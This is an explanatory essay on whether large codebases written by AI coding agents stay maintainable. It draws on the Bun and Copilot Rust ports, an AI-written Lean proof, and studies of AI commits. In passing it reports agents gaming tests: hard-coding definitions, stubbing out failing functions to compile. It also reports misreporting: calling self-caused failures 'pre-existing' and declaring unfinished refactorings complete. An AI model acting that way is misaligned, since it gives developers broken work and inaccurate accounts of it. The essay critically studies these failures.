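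Agents can keep undoing earlier repairs when the code doesn't record the reasons for them. Suppose a shop's program uses the function `price()` for both invoices and refunds. Invoices are leaving out tax, so one session adds tax inside `price()`. This breaks refunds, which already add tax themselves. The next session gets a report about refunds and removes the tax from `price()`, which makes invoices wrong again. Each repair is sensible for the bug that was reported. To stop the cycle, an agent has to find out that invoices need `price()` to include tax and refunds need it not to, but nothing in the code records why the tax was there.

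Even an agent that remembered all its past sessions would struggle to fit the compiler into its context window. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) puts the source at 106,000 lines in 351 files, which is probably too much even for the window of Claude Fable 5.1, released seven months later. Test output also takes up space in the agent's context window, so Carlini had to limit how much the tests printed.

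An agent therefore has to choose which files to read before a repair, and it may miss code that depends on the lines it changes. This becomes more likely as the program grows and its parts become more tightly coupled. An experienced developer can sometimes remember the code the agent missed, but on some projects nobody knows the whole program any more. The Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

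### Repairs that make the next repair harder

The quickest way to fix a bug is usually to patch the function where it appears. An agent can add a branch for the failing case and leave the rest of the code alone, as the agent in SlopCodeBench kept doing in its 240-line `main()`. But special cases can interact, so a new branch may work by itself and fail in combination with an earlier one. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions in one function allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and testing each condition on its own covers only ten of them.

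Agents sometimes patch a function even when they have identified a better repair. One user of Claude Code wrote that Opus 4.6 would describe the right structural fix, call it too large or too expensive, and apply a stopgap. When the user made it undo the stopgap, it made the proper fix, usually in less time than the stopgap had taken. This one account suggests that the model could make the better repair but needed someone to insist on it.

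Agents also duplicate existing functions. Carlini found this so common in AI-written code that one of the 16 agents had the job of merging duplicates. In *After months of coding with LLMs*, Willison quotes Alberto Fortin, an experienced developer who used Claude and the coding tool Cursor to rewrite a system in 2025. Fortin had built quickly without reviewing the code closely. When he inspected it, he found two similarly named files that did nearly the same job, and the same method declared in several files. One parameter was called `WebAPIprovider` in one place and `webApi` in another.

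Inconsistent names make duplicates hard to find. A case-sensitive search for `webApi` misses `WebAPIprovider`. An agent fixing a bug in how the parameter works may therefore update one version, see its test pass and stop. The bug remains in the other version, and an agent in a later session may treat it as a new problem.

An unfinished refactoring can leave a program with two versions of the same function. The user who described the stopgaps also reported that Opus 4.6 would add a new version of a function, move some of the program over to it and declare the job complete, while most of the program still used the old one. In this user's experience, it never finished a refactoring that involved more than about 100 calls to a function, even with a context window of 1 million tokens. An agent starting a new session then finds two working functions with no sign of which one is meant to be kept.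 If it repairs the newer one, the repair doesn't affect most of the program.

### How test results mislead an agent

When a test fails after an edit, the agent needs to know whether the test passed before the edit. The same user wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 would break something and then dismiss the failing test as a "pre-existing failure", almost never checking whether this was true. An agent can easily check by running the test on the last saved version of the code. Agents also oversell their results in research, where there may be no failing test to contradict them.

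When an agent runs in a loop of fresh sessions, its excuse that a test failure was pre-existing can become true. If one session leaves a test failing, the failure predates the next session, and the agent then has no reason to suspect any particular change.

Carlini's set-up could produce a similar mix-up between agents. Running every test took too long, so by default each agent ran a fixed random sample of 1% or 10%. An agent could tell which tests in its sample it had broken because the sample stayed the same, and different agents ran different samples to cover more of the tests. But with a 10% sample, an agent that breaks one test has a 90% chance of not running it. The chance that at least one of the other 15 agents has that test in its sample is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. So the agent that discovers a failure will often not be the one that caused it. Stricter continuous integration helps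 because it can reject a faulty change before another agent builds on it.

Agents also tend to repair whatever the visible tests measure. Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Suppose a compiler's test needs one definition from a standard library file. An agent can make the compiler read such files, or it can write that one definition into the compiler. The test passes either way, but the second repair fails when a user's program needs another definition. If the agent then adds that one too, the list of special cases grows and the compiler still can't read the files. Lattner complains about this kind of hard-coding.

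Using GCC as an oracle can expose a wrong result in any kernel file, but if the result is right, it can't show that the compiler's own code will be hard to extend.

### The same decline in smaller projects

A program can reach this state well before it has 100,000 lines. In *Failing Faster*, the programmer Dave Thomas describes a language for drawing pictures that he had written by hand, as a hobby, over about eight years. Within an hour, Claude got the old code running again and combined the best parts of two versions, with every test passing. For a week, Thomas added features at what he calls an intoxicating speed.

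In the second week, new features took longer and changes caused regressions. Sometimes a fix to A broke B, and the fix to B broke A again. Thomas had been reviewing the changes and steering the work, but when he read through the code he found duplication, "local fixes to global problems" and many special cases. It had taken 18 hours over five evenings.

Thomas doesn't blame AI for this. As a consultant, he had seen human teams get their code into the same state by adding features without cleaning up, though it took them 18 months or more. This is an experienced programmer's impression, and he wrote some of the project's code himself. But if he is right, much of the decline comes from a way of working that agents have made faster, and reviewing each change isn't enough, because a change can look reasonable on its own while duplicating code that already exists in several places.

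The developer of a program called k10s had Claude write it over seven months and about 30 sessions, without ever reading the code properly. Much of the program ended up in a "god object", a single object that does far too many jobs. Claude explained the tangled structure well when asked. The developer then tried three or four times to refactor it, but every attempt caused new faults that were harder to track down than the old ones, because so many other parts of the program implicitly depended on the object.

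In May 2026, the developer was starting again in Rust, this time designing the structure by hand before Claude wrote any code. The failed attempts to repair the old program show that an agent can explain a program correctly and still fail to change it safely. They don't prove that repair was impossible, because each attempt used up the developer's daily allowance of Claude before the code was stable. A larger allowance or better tests might have helped.

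Software Improvement Group, which sells code quality assessments, says autonomous agents built a system in a week and ran up €10 million to €15 million in usage fees, more than 500 times the cost of Carlini's compiler (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding tools raise debt & security risks, SIG warns*). The company described the code as nearly unmaintainable. Lagonsin doesn't identify the system or give its size, and there is no account of anyone trying to repair it.

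The company has a commercial interest in such warnings, and its standards are strict. It rates 86% of the code in its benchmark below its recommended level of maintainability. Only 1.9% of the production code in the benchmark is AI-generated, so people must have written most of the code that falls short. The company also says the productivity gains from AI can disappear once a codebase reaches 100,000 lines. That is about the size of Carlini's compiler, but agents have since completed rewrites of much larger programs, so size alone doesn't determine the outcome.

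### Is the limit in the model or the method?

Carlini chose the endless loop and the fresh starts to find out what agents could do without supervision, and another project could leave both out. Opus 4.6 tended to write stopgaps and leave refactorings unfinished, but a later model might not.

Newer models have raised the limit. Carlini tried the compiler project on every generation of the Claude 4 series. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux.

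Agents can also work for longer without losing track. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Alberti of the coding-agent company Cognition says that before Claude Fable, an agent could stay on task for a few minutes, or perhaps an hour. An earlier Opus model technically finished a database migration for Cognition but introduced a series of subtle bugs. This is a customer story published by the company that sells the model. Staying on task overnight is also a different skill from repairing a program that has been growing for months.

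Some of the old habits remain in Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic advises developers to "say who owns the code" if their agent duplicates code when it should merge it, or points out faults close to its work without fixing them. This suggests that the agent's instructions are part of the cause. Anthropic also warns that the model sometimes stops before finishing a long task and leaves a list of what remains, more often at low and medium effort settings. If it stops during a refactoring, the old version of a function can end up beside the new one. Anthropic doesn't say how common any of these problems are.

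Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the compiler project with a later model. Other ambitious builds exist, such as the Windows-style kernel whose core Claude Fable 5 wrote in Rust (*Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*). The kernel boots in an emulator and passes all its own tests. This shows how fast the model can write code but gives little evidence of how well it can repair it.

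The closest comparison is Ginux, a new kernel that runs programs made for Linux. Gregory Kurtzer, a co-founder of the Linux distribution CentOS, announced it in October 2026, using Carlini's compiler as a reference point. Huxiu's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026) reports that the kernel has about 139,000 lines, written with OpenAI's Codex in 11 days for about $8,000. It can start Rocky Linux 10, a complete operating system that normally runs on the Linux kernel.

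Kurtzer changed the method as well as the model. The agent worked in one continuous task instead of thousands of separate sessions, although Codex still shortens the task's history when it gets too long. Kurtzer set the architecture and constraints, interpreted failures, and made the agent pass many checks along the way. He says that unguided vibe coding wouldn't have worked. So we can't tell from this project how much of the improvement came from the newer model and how much from an expert's direction.

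In *Ginux*, Kurtzer calls the kernel a research prototype with narrow compatibility and does not claim it is ready for production. According to Huxiu, he also considers long-term maintenance one of the main obstacles to wider use, and an 11-day build is too short to test it.

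## Which large programs built by agents have held up, and why?

Agents have translated two programs into Rust, each several times the size of Carlini's compiler, and both are in everyday use. They have also written a computer-checked mathematical proof of 13 million lines and fixed hundreds of bugs in Anthropic's code. These projects are the best evidence that large agent-built codebases don't have to fail.

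### How 64 agents translated Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and tools such as Claude Code depend on it. Bun's developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to free memory themselves. They kept finding crashes and leaks because the code freed memory too early, twice or never. In Rust, most of these mistakes are prevented because the compiler rejects the code or the memory is freed automatically.

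In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, had agents translate all 535,496 lines of its Zig code into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is writing about his employer's product.

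Finishing the rewrite in 11 days avoids one of the usual reasons that rewrites fail, because the old program hardly changes in that time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take 18 or more, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must then match.

Sumner asked the agents to turn each Zig file into a Rust file with the same structure. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the answers as a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

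Every change passed through at least four agents. One wrote the code, two reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, a change compiled cleanly but freed an object's memory immediately after handing the object to a library to close later. A reviewer noticed that the library would keep using the freed memory and then free it again.

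Up to 64 agents worked at once. Early on, agents sharing a folder disrupted one another's work with git commands, so Sumner banned those commands and split the agents across four copies of the code. The first complete translation didn't work, and compiling it revealed about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced the failing functions with empty stubs and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped writing them within hours. He generally corrected the instructions rather than the code, so each correction applied to all the agents.

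The main check was Bun's existing test suite. Its developers had written the tests in TypeScript rather than in Bun's own implementation language, so the same tests worked on both versions. On Debian Linux, about 60,000 tests make 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the new code on May 14, after every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

### What has gone wrong with Bun since

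By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside `assert`, but Rust leaves `debug_assert!` checks out of release builds. One such check also added a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page during development, so page updates worked in debug builds but sometimes broke in release builds.

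Another regression came from a placeholder that had not been replaced. An agent had used 64 in place of 2,048, with a comment that the real value would be added in a later phase. The smaller value cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. More than a million checks had passed with the wrong number in place.

The upkeep has gone well so far. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. The new version fixes 128 bugs that users can reproduce in the old one. In one test, building the same project 2,000 times left the old version using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. The team had tried to fix this memory problem in Zig but wasn't confident enough to merge the fix. At least one change therefore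 became easier after the port, though more because of Rust's automatic clean-up than because of the agents' style.

On July 19, Bun's Rust version was still available only in early test builds and inside products such as Claude Code. The count of 19 therefore comes from about eight weeks of use, before a regular release.

### GitHub's rebuild, one component at a time

The Copilot runtime is the software that runs GitHub's coding agent. It manages sessions, tools and calls to the model, and editors such as VS Code rely on it. GitHub wanted to build it directly into other programs, but this was difficult while it depended on Node.js to run its TypeScript code. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite that would have been impractical for GitHub before agents.

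*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) gives the main figures from Toub's account. The new runtime has more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, drove most of the work over about three and a half months, spending three weeks of his own time. The AI usage cost around $120,000. He estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

Unlike Sumner, who replaced Bun all at once, GitHub's team ported its Copilot runtime one component at a time, merging each into the live codebase and releasing the product 135 times along the way. An interface called N-API let the new Rust components work with the remaining TypeScript. If a release had a problem, the most recently ported components were the likely cause. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took 128 pull requests (proposed changes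 that others can review before merging) and that the team used both automated tests and human review.

That is an average of more than 6,000 lines per pull request, far more than a person can review closely. Jovanović (2026) says in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines. Jovanović adds that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other languages, so the popular story of one engineer and a team of agents is only narrowly true.

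In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime is three to six times faster as a separate program and six to 21 times faster in the mode where it runs inside another program, which users still had to switch on in October. These benchmarks don't measure how easy the code is to change. Engineer's Codex also warns that agents rewriting a program miss the old version's hidden behaviour, which caused most of Bun's regressions.

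### A proof of 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

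The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that records how each statement breaks down into smaller ones. Agents could look up which pieces were ready to prove instead of working this out from the code. Each statement and its proof had their own file, which compiled independently, so dozens of agents could work without editing the same files.

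In Lean, the theorem itself takes only a couple of lines:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0)
    (hn : n > 2) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The part before the last colon lists the assumptions, and the part after it is the conclusion. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions and the basic axioms in every case, whereas a test suite checks only the cases someone thought to include. An agent also can't pass by hard-coding a few answers, as Carlini's agents did. A person needs to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the 13 million lines below them.

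Someone still has to check that the statement is the right one. If the fourth assumption were `n < 0`, no number in `ℕ` could satisfy it, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of a useless theorem. For this reason, Abramov (2026), in *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture*, asked people who knew the field to check the statement of another AI-written proof. Abramov also mentions the chance of a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking. For a theorem as short and famous as Fermat's, the risk of a wrong statement is tiny.

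Lean doesn't check whether people can read a proof or reuse its parts. In *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard confirms that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem checks out. But it takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's shared mathematics library, even on a machine with 96 processor cores, and moving between files can be slow. Buzzard leads a project to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem, and he still has to add the basic objects of modern number theory to the library and write a document that lets people explore the proof.

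Later, in November, Anthropic used 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 to write another proof, which took 28.7 hours and was one-seventh as long. The agents had a head start, including 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof. Both proofs pass Lean's checks, so passing doesn't mean that the code is concise.

Untidy code also does less damage in a proof than in an ordinary program, because later theorems rely on what an earlier theorem states, regardless of how the agent proved it. An agent can therefore write an ugly 5,000-line proof of a clearly stated theorem without making other proofs harder to change. The long functions in SlopCodeBench were not isolated from the rest of the code in this way.

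### Repairing code at Anthropic

The fourth case is a set of repairs to a working system. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000 in Anthropic's API, the interface other programs use to reach its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

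At 250 working days a year, that comes to about a day and a quarter per fix. So the work was probably a long list of modest repairs, which suits agents that each start with little knowledge of the codebase. The number of errors fell too far for the repairs to have stalled, as repairs did in Carlini's compiler.

However, a fix can lower the error count without solving the problem, by hiding the error and returning a wrong answer. Anthropic doesn't say how it ruled this out, how many unrelated regressions the fixes caused, or whether people or agents had written the faulty code.

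### Which conditions mattered?

These projects had an independent way to check the work, a mostly settled design, and an expert in charge. A fifth project, described by OpenAI, is a useful comparison because its agent, Codex, started from an almost empty folder.

| Project | Independent check | Design at the start | Expert's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | Old program and its tests | Copied from the old program | Its creator supervised closely |
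| Copilot runtime | Old program and automated tests | Old program as a guide | One engineer led, others reviewed |
| Fermat, September | Lean | Published proof | A researcher gave direction |
| Fermat, November | Lean | List of 60 statements | None during the run |
| 800 fixes | Count of API errors | Existing system | One engineer oversaw the work |
| OpenAI's program | Not stated | A few templates | Three engineers directed Codex |

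A good check isn't enough by itself. Carlini's compiler also had an oracle and large test suites, yet its agents kept breaking working code. Bun's agents wrote empty stubs as a shortcut, and the compiler checking their code would have accepted them, but Sumner was watching and changed the rules. The two projects used different models, so supervision may not explain the whole difference.

Expert supervision matters less when an automatic check covers everything the program has to get right. In the November run, the only messages to the lead agent after the start were 19 automatic reminders of the time left. Nobody had to watch for shortcuts, because Lean rejects an incomplete proof. Bun's tests didn't cover everything, so a person had to look for the gaps.

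An existing program isn't essential either. OpenAI's three engineers had Codex produce about a million lines in five months, with no human-written code to build on. They merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, about 3.5 per engineer per day, and OpenAI says throughput increased over time. If the code had become badly tangled, the pace would probably have dropped. But OpenAI is describing its own product, and a count of merged changes doesn't show how many repaired earlier ones.

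The ports and the proof also had a fixed end point, which may matter as much as the other conditions. The agents translated each part of Bun and corrected the translation until it behaved like the original. The agents in SlopCodeBench and SWE-Milestone struggled when they had to fit a stream of new requests into a structure designed for something else, which the agents porting Bun didn't have to do. So the ports are strong evidence that agents can write large working programs, but weaker evidence that they can keep extending them.

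### Does research code meet these conditions?

Some AI research code can be checked against a version that already works. If a laboratory wants a faster version of an existing training program, researchers can run the old and new versions on the same data and compare the results. Anthropic gives each new model a small task of this kind, speeding up training code that must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026.

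A new experiment usually has an expert in charge but meets none of the other conditions. Its design changes as results come in, and it seldom has an oracle. Researchers can still check parts of it, for instance by running a new grader on 100 answers that people have already marked, or by confirming that no test question appears in the training data. But these checks can't establish whether the experiment's result, such as a score of 64%, is correct.

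Sumner also spent most of 11 days watching one port, and few researchers could do that for every experiment. Another advantage of the API fixes was that each failure produced an error Anthropic could count. A silent error in a training run wouldn't be counted, so agents could remove every visible error and still leave the silent one in place.

### Will the code still be easy to change in a year?

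It is too early to know. By early December 2026, Bun's Rust code had been in the main codebase for less than seven months, and GitHub's rebuild and the Fermat proof had been public for about three months.

Bun has the best prospects, because its maintainers already know the design. Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust, and he compared much of the two side by side. But a faithful translation also keeps the old program's duplication and tangled functions. In July, about 4% of the Rust code was in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler can't guarantee that the code uses memory correctly. The team plans to reduce this by gradually refactoring it into more typical Rust. The refactoring will test the code's maintainability better than the port did, because the Rust will no longer match the Zig file by file.

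The Fermat proof doesn't need new features, but Lean and its library keep changing, so someone will have to update the proof to keep it compiling with later versions. Maintaining GitHub's runtime is a harder test, because developers must keep adding features and nobody has read all of the code. The most useful evidence would be how long the same team takes to fix a typical bug before and after the rebuild, and how often a fix breaks something else.

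## What do studies of developers and real repositories show?

The big ports don't show how AI-written code fares in general, because few projects have an old program to copy or an expert who can watch the agents for 11 days. To find out, researchers have studied thousands of public repositories. In one experiment, they timed developers as they extended code that other people had written with an AI assistant.

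### Warnings in 300,000 AI-written commits

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits whose records named an AI tool as author or co-author. The commits came from 6,299 public GitHub projects and involved five tools: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. The researchers ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, which looks for suspicious patterns without running the program. They counted a new warning as an issue the commit introduced if it appeared on a line the commit had changed.

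In the study, 9.1% of commits introduced at least one issue, ranging from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Those commits averaged more than 17 issues each. Of the 484,366 issues, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to understand or change but don't necessarily break it. About one commit in 180 introduced a correctness issue, such as using a variable that doesn't exist, and about one in 60 introduced a possible security problem.

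Some smells are worse than untidy. The most common one was code that catches every kind of error at once, which turned up 41,374 times. Claude Code wrote this example for a project called ArchiveBox:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

The program tries to read a data file. If the file is missing or damaged, the last two lines make Python ignore the problem and continue without the data. ArchiveBox's developers fixed this within hours. In a training pipeline, the same two lines would turn a crash into a silent error.

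Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project and found that 22.7% remained. The rate was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%), which suggests that developers usually either remove an issue early or leave it for a long time. They also counted an issue as resolved if someone had deleted or rewritten the whole file, so some of the missing issues were never specifically repaired.

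AI-written commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. But they introduced about three security issues for every two they fixed.

The study's main weakness is that it has no human comparison, so it does not show whether people introduce issues in 5% of their commits or in 15%. Liu and colleagues left one out because many developers use AI without recording it, which meant they had no reliable way to pick out purely human commits. Two of the researchers also checked 99 of the warnings by hand and found that about one in seven was a false alarm. The number of warnings is also a poor measure of how much work the problems take to fix, since an unused variable takes seconds to delete and a bad data format can take weeks to replace.

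### What happens to agents' code after merging?

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded when a later commit changed or deleted each line. They compared agent lines with human lines in the same project, so that they wouldn't mistake a fast-moving project for one with bad code.

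The study's main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how likely an agent line and a human line are to be changed at any given moment. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For all kinds of changes combined, the ratio was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with agent code being changed a good deal more often. The ratio varied so much between projects that the average describes few of them well.

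The reasons for the changes did differ. Agent lines needed corrective maintenance, which means bug fixes, security fixes and reversals of earlier changes, at 1.49 times the rate of human lines (interval 1.05 to 2.12). Six months after merging, bug fixes had changed only 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Agents made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agent lines, and people made the rest.

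Agents' commits also introduced serious security warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per line of source code. When agents had written ten percentage points more of a project's code, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. The figure was similar for commits made by people, so human developers appear to do some of the repair work.

The "human" lines in this study may include code that developers pasted from a chatbot or accepted from an autocomplete tool. That would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

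### Does skipping review cause the extra maintenance?

Xia and Miller also tested six project characteristics that might explain why agent code had a heavier maintenance burden in some projects than in others. The share of pull requests merged without code review had the clearest link. Each additional 10 percentage points was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. By this estimate, a project that merges 60% of its pull requests unreviewed would have a ratio about a third higher than one that merges 10%.

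Nobody assigned these projects to review their code or skip it, so we can't conclude that review prevents the extra work. For example, a lone developer building a prototype might merge everything unreviewed and ask agents for rough drafts to replace a week later. Those agent lines would be replaced just as soon if someone had reviewed them. Comparing agent lines with human lines in the same project doesn't solve this problem, because the developer may write the permanent parts by hand. The cause could also run the other way, if a team that is busy repairing agents' code has no time left for reviews.

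The burden in this analysis includes every later change to a line, even for a new feature, so the link isn't specifically with bugs. The statistical evidence is also weak. The ratio is an estimated 1.75 times as high with no review as with full review, but the interval runs from 1.01 to 3.04, which barely excludes no effect. All six characteristics together explain 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller add that weak testing also points to a heavier burden, but in their table, projects that changed more test files had a heavier burden, though the association wasn't significant.

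### How the same code can give different answers

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) lists several conflicting results on how long agents' code lasts. One team found that human lines outlast those of every agent it studied, while another researcher found that some agents' code is changed less often than human code. To see how much of the disagreement comes from the method, Rahman and colleagues took 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways.

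A study's results depend partly on whether it counts pull requests or lines of code. For example, an agent might make ten pull requests. Nine add ten lines each, which nobody touches again, and the tenth adds 910 lines, which a developer soon rewrites. So 10% of the agent's pull requests needed changing, but 91% of its lines did.

Researchers also have to choose whether to treat lines as independent. A commit that renames a variable throughout a project may change 5,000 lines. A statistical test that treats these as 5,000 separate pieces of evidence will greatly overstate the certainty of the results, because they all come from one decision in one project.

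This second choice mattered most for Devin, an agent that works with little supervision. When Rahman and colleagues treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that Devin's code was changed sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines from the same project being related, only three did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Code from tools that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot in this data, tended to last longer than human code, and almost no combination of choices reversed this.

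Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data and likewise found no significant overall difference between agent and human code within projects. But the finding of extra corrective work depended on how they decided which commits were fixes. Keyword rules, which look for words such as "fix" in the commit message, agreed poorly with human labels, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models scored about 0.7, which is roughly the level of agreement between two people.

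Xia and Miller classified commits with keyword rules first and used a language model for the unclear cases. Their classifier scored 0.94 against one author's labels, but on only 100 commits. Agents make many of the changes to agent code, so if they write "fix" in their commit messages more often than people do, some of the gap could come from wording. The 49% figure is therefore less certain than the finding that overall maintenance is similar.

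A line's survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality. Code can last because it is correct, because nobody uses it, or because it is so tangled that nobody wants to change it.

*Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents for Code Refactoring and Maintainability* (Joshi, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares agents' pull requests with people's. Joshi assembled 4.9 million pull requests and analysed 321,986 of them. Agents refactored less often than people and in fewer ways, which fits what Orlanski and colleagues saw in SlopCodeBench. Code that agents had modified was more likely to contain code smells after merging, and developers returned to it more often. But typical changes in maintainability scores were broadly similar to those for human code. The thesis tracks code for only two months after merging. Its full text is under embargo until January 2027, so other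 researchers can't yet check how large the differences are.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found more favourable results in 37,623 pull requests made between December 2024 and July 2025. Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human changes. Across all five agents, the code was less likely than human code to contain a security smell, mainly because it had fewer passwords typed into the source and fewer risky commands that run text as code. This seems to contradict Xia and Miller's security results, but the two studies used different projects, periods and definitions of a security problem. Codex's low revert rate could also mean that developers gave it easier jobs.

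### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor?

Tracking individual lines of code can't show whether a whole project becomes harder to work on. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. It dates each adoption by the first commit that contained a Cursor settings file.

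The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. If complexity rose by 50% in projects that adopted Cursor and by 10% in similar projects over the same months, only the extra rise would count as Cursor's effect. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor, and their histories before adoption were similar enough to make that plausible.

In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines as they would have without it. After two months, the gain had disappeared. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% on average and complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. (The paper's discussion gives 25% for complexity, without explaining the difference.) Duplication didn't change significantly, though it did in SlopCodeBench.

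Most of the increase came from having more code, as with the architectural smells that Zhu and colleagues counted. In a second analysis that allowed for the growth of the codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and increased complexity by only 9%. That 9% suggests that Cursor users' code was more complex than its size would predict.

The second analysis also found that when a project's complexity or warnings rose, it added fewer lines the following month. This is some of the best evidence from real projects that complicated code slows people down. But complexity would have to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel out the boost from Cursor, and neither rose nearly that much. He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, got frustrated and used it less. Lines added is a poor measure of progress, because a team that spends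 a month removing duplicate code adds very few.

The study's main weakness is that these projects chose to adopt Cursor. A team might adopt Cursor because it is about to build something large, which would raise output and complexity even without the tool. He et al. matched projects on six months of past activity, but past activity doesn't show what a team plans to build. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not apply to a company with dedicated testers and required code reviews.

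Earlier reports from GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing code, suggested that developers revise AI-assisted code more often. The reports measured churn, the rate at which developers revise code, across millions of changed lines. But according to Rahman and colleagues, GitClear measured totals, so other changes in how people work could have affected the result. GitClear also benefits if customers worry about the quality of their code.

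### Timing developers on someone else's code

The most direct way to measure maintainability is to give a developer unfamiliar code, ask for a change and see how long it takes. Borg, Hewett and colleagues did this in *Echoes of AI* (2025) with 151 volunteers, 95% of them professional developers. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. A journal published the study in 2026.

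In the first phase, developers produced 76 solutions by adding a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. About half of these developers used AI assistants. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. For example, they had to let users search by cost in code where the previous developer had added a search by time.

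The assistants dated from late 2024. Copilot was the most common, with 21 users, followed by ChatGPT with 13, Cursor with nine, JetBrains AI with five and Claude with four. Many developers used more than one. Some let a tool write large parts of the code, but nobody gave the whole task to an autonomous agent.

| Result of the second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | p-value |
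|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend it | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of lines tested | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Developer's own productivity rating (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In a second, Bayesian analysis, which estimates how probable different effects are, Borg and colleagues found that code quality was slightly higher, by 0.10 points, when the first developer habitually used AI. They estimated a 76% probability that such code was also faster to extend, but this fell below 40% when they started from a more pessimistic assumption about AI. So they didn't find a reliable difference in either direction.

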